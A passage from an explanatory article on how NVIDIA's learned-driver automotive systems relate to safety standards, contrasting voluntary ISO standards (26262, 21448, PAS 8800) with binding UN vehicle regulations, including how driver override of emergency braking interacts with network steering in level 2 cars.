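Cars that combine a learned driver with a rule-based stack could need a lot of retesting, because tests of one pair do not carry over automatically to another. NVIDIA plans to update the software over the air, and Mercedes-Benz works with a different partner, Momenta, on its driver assistance in China.

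### Voluntary standards and binding rules

In its safety report, NVIDIA lists the standards and regulations its inspection laboratory uses to check automotive systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. United Nations vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them.

ISO 26262 deals with failures. NVIDIA interprets it to mean that a level 2 system must detect a failure and return control to the driver, while a more automated car must keep operating until it reaches a minimal-risk state. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the intended function is inadequate or people misuse it in a foreseeable way. The laboratory's list also includes ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of artificial intelligence in vehicles.

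A stuck override signal is a failure, so it falls under ISO 26262. But if emergency braking cuts a competent swerve short, both systems may be working as designed. That hazard fits ISO 21448 better, and a manufacturer who analysed only component failures could miss it.

The binding rules on the list include United Nations regulations on steering, automated lane keeping and emergency braking. Under the original 2020 text of the emergency braking regulation, the driver has the right to interrupt the braking by steering. This raises a problem in a level 2 car, where a person is still the driver but a network also steers. The car has to distinguish the person's steering from the network's, or the network could cancel the braking.
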